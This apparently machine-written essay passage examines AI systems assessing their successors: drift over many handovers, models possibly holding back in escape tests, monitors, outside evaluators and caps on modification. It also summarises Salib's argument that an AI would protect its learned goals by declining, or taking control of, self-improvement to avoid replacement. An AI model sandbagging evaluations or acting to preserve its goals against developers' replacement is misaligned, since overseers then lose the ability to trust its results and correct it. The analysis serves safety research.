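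### When the system helps to assess its successor

Developers could speed up assessment by giving more of it to AI, but the assessor's reliability then becomes a premise of the argument. Let b(k) be the chance that version *k* has drifted. Let *m* be the chance that a version with good goals approves a successor that has drifted. If we assume, pessimistically, that a drifted version always produces and approves another drifted version, then

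b(k+1) ≤ b(k) + m

and after N handovers the chance of drift is at most b(0) + N × m. If b(0) is 1% and *m* is 0.1%, the limit after 50 handovers is 6%. Better checks at each handover lower *m*, but leave the 1% for the first version as it was. The successors' good reports cannot reduce it either, because an assessor that had drifted might write the same reports. Evidence for the starting point has to come from somewhere else. The Löbian obstacle is a version of this problem for systems that rely on proof.

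OpenAI already faces the problem in its security tests. It looks for weaknesses in its training environment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. If they find none, the environment may be secure, or the models may have held back, as Astra could do undetected when told to. Nothing suggests that they held back, but the result is no more reliable than the assumption that they tried.

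A protected verifier, like the one in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, stops the regress for claims that a fixed test can settle, because the verifier used to check version 1,000 is the same one that engineers examined before version 1. But the verifier doesn't adapt as the system changes. Once the hospital gives its program a new kind of work, the engineers must change the verifier and make a new argument for that change.

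People could do the assessing themselves if they can understand the evidence without relying on the system's own account. But when they are reviewing 50 transcripts a week out of tens of millions, they depend on automatic monitors to choose what they see. Greater capability makes the problem worse. In News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, warn that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

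Independent evaluators do not share the developer's interest in a favourable result. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. One, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine four claims, including that training did not reward attempts to undermine safeguards and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be left out of the published reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but said the arrangement fell short of Altman's earlier promise to give them the same access as employees. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators. Outside evaluators can make a shared mistake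 less likely, but if they use the developer's records and AI tools, they rely on some of the same premises.

A limit on modifications stops the chain from growing. In the example, a maximum risk of 2% would allow ten handovers, after which people would have to establish trust again from outside. As a stopgap, Westover suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until it is six months old. A model could then help build its successor at most twice a year, which would leave about as much time for each assessment as Anthropic's pilot took.

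OpenAI proposes a different limit, on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could still monitor their models. OpenAI favours measuring progress by perplexity combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A system could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold. Either limit provides time for an assessment, but people still need a method for it.

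### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

The system might also limit its own changes. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable successor threatens an AI for the same reasons that a more capable AI threatens people. He uses words such as "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act, so the argument does not depend on whether AI has feelings.

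Suppose developers train an AI by rewarding it for making paper clips. It may learn to value bending metal, because that is what earned the rewards. If it then trained a better AI with the same rewards, the new one might discover that casting is more efficient than bending, and come to value casting. This would be a disaster by the first AI's standards, since the new AI would use all the metal for casting and might disable anything that got in its way. Copying the reward rule would not preserve the first AI's goal, because neither AI pursues the rule itself. The first AI would have to copy the goal it learned, which is spread across billions of parameters in a form that nobody can yet read.

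Whether an AI declines to improve itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the danger and align its successor. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of these and alignment the hardest. On that ordering, an AI would understand the risk before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. He predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment came first, an AI would have no reason to wait. So any method that let people verify a successor's goals might also remove an AI's reason for restraint, if the AI could use the method too.

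The strongest objection is that developers can replace an AI even if it declines to improve itself. Suppose that a successor built by the AI has a 60% chance of sharing its goals, and one built by its developers has a 10% chance. An AI that wants its goals to survive should then build the successor itself, despite the 40% chance of failure. Salib considers competition between AIs, and suggests that they might cooperate to hold back from self-improvement more easily than people can. But that would not stop developers from replacing them, and an AI that could stop developers would itself be a serious danger.

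Companies also decide when to train the next model. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from 1% to 26%, which shows that AI can contribute a great deal to that work without first deciding that it wants a successor. This does not refute Salib, whose prediction depended on AIs getting what they want. But the hospital could not use his argument in a safety case, because its engineers would have to show that version 41 has goals it would act to protect and recognises the risk that a successor poses to them. They have no reliable way to find out what version 41 is pursuing.
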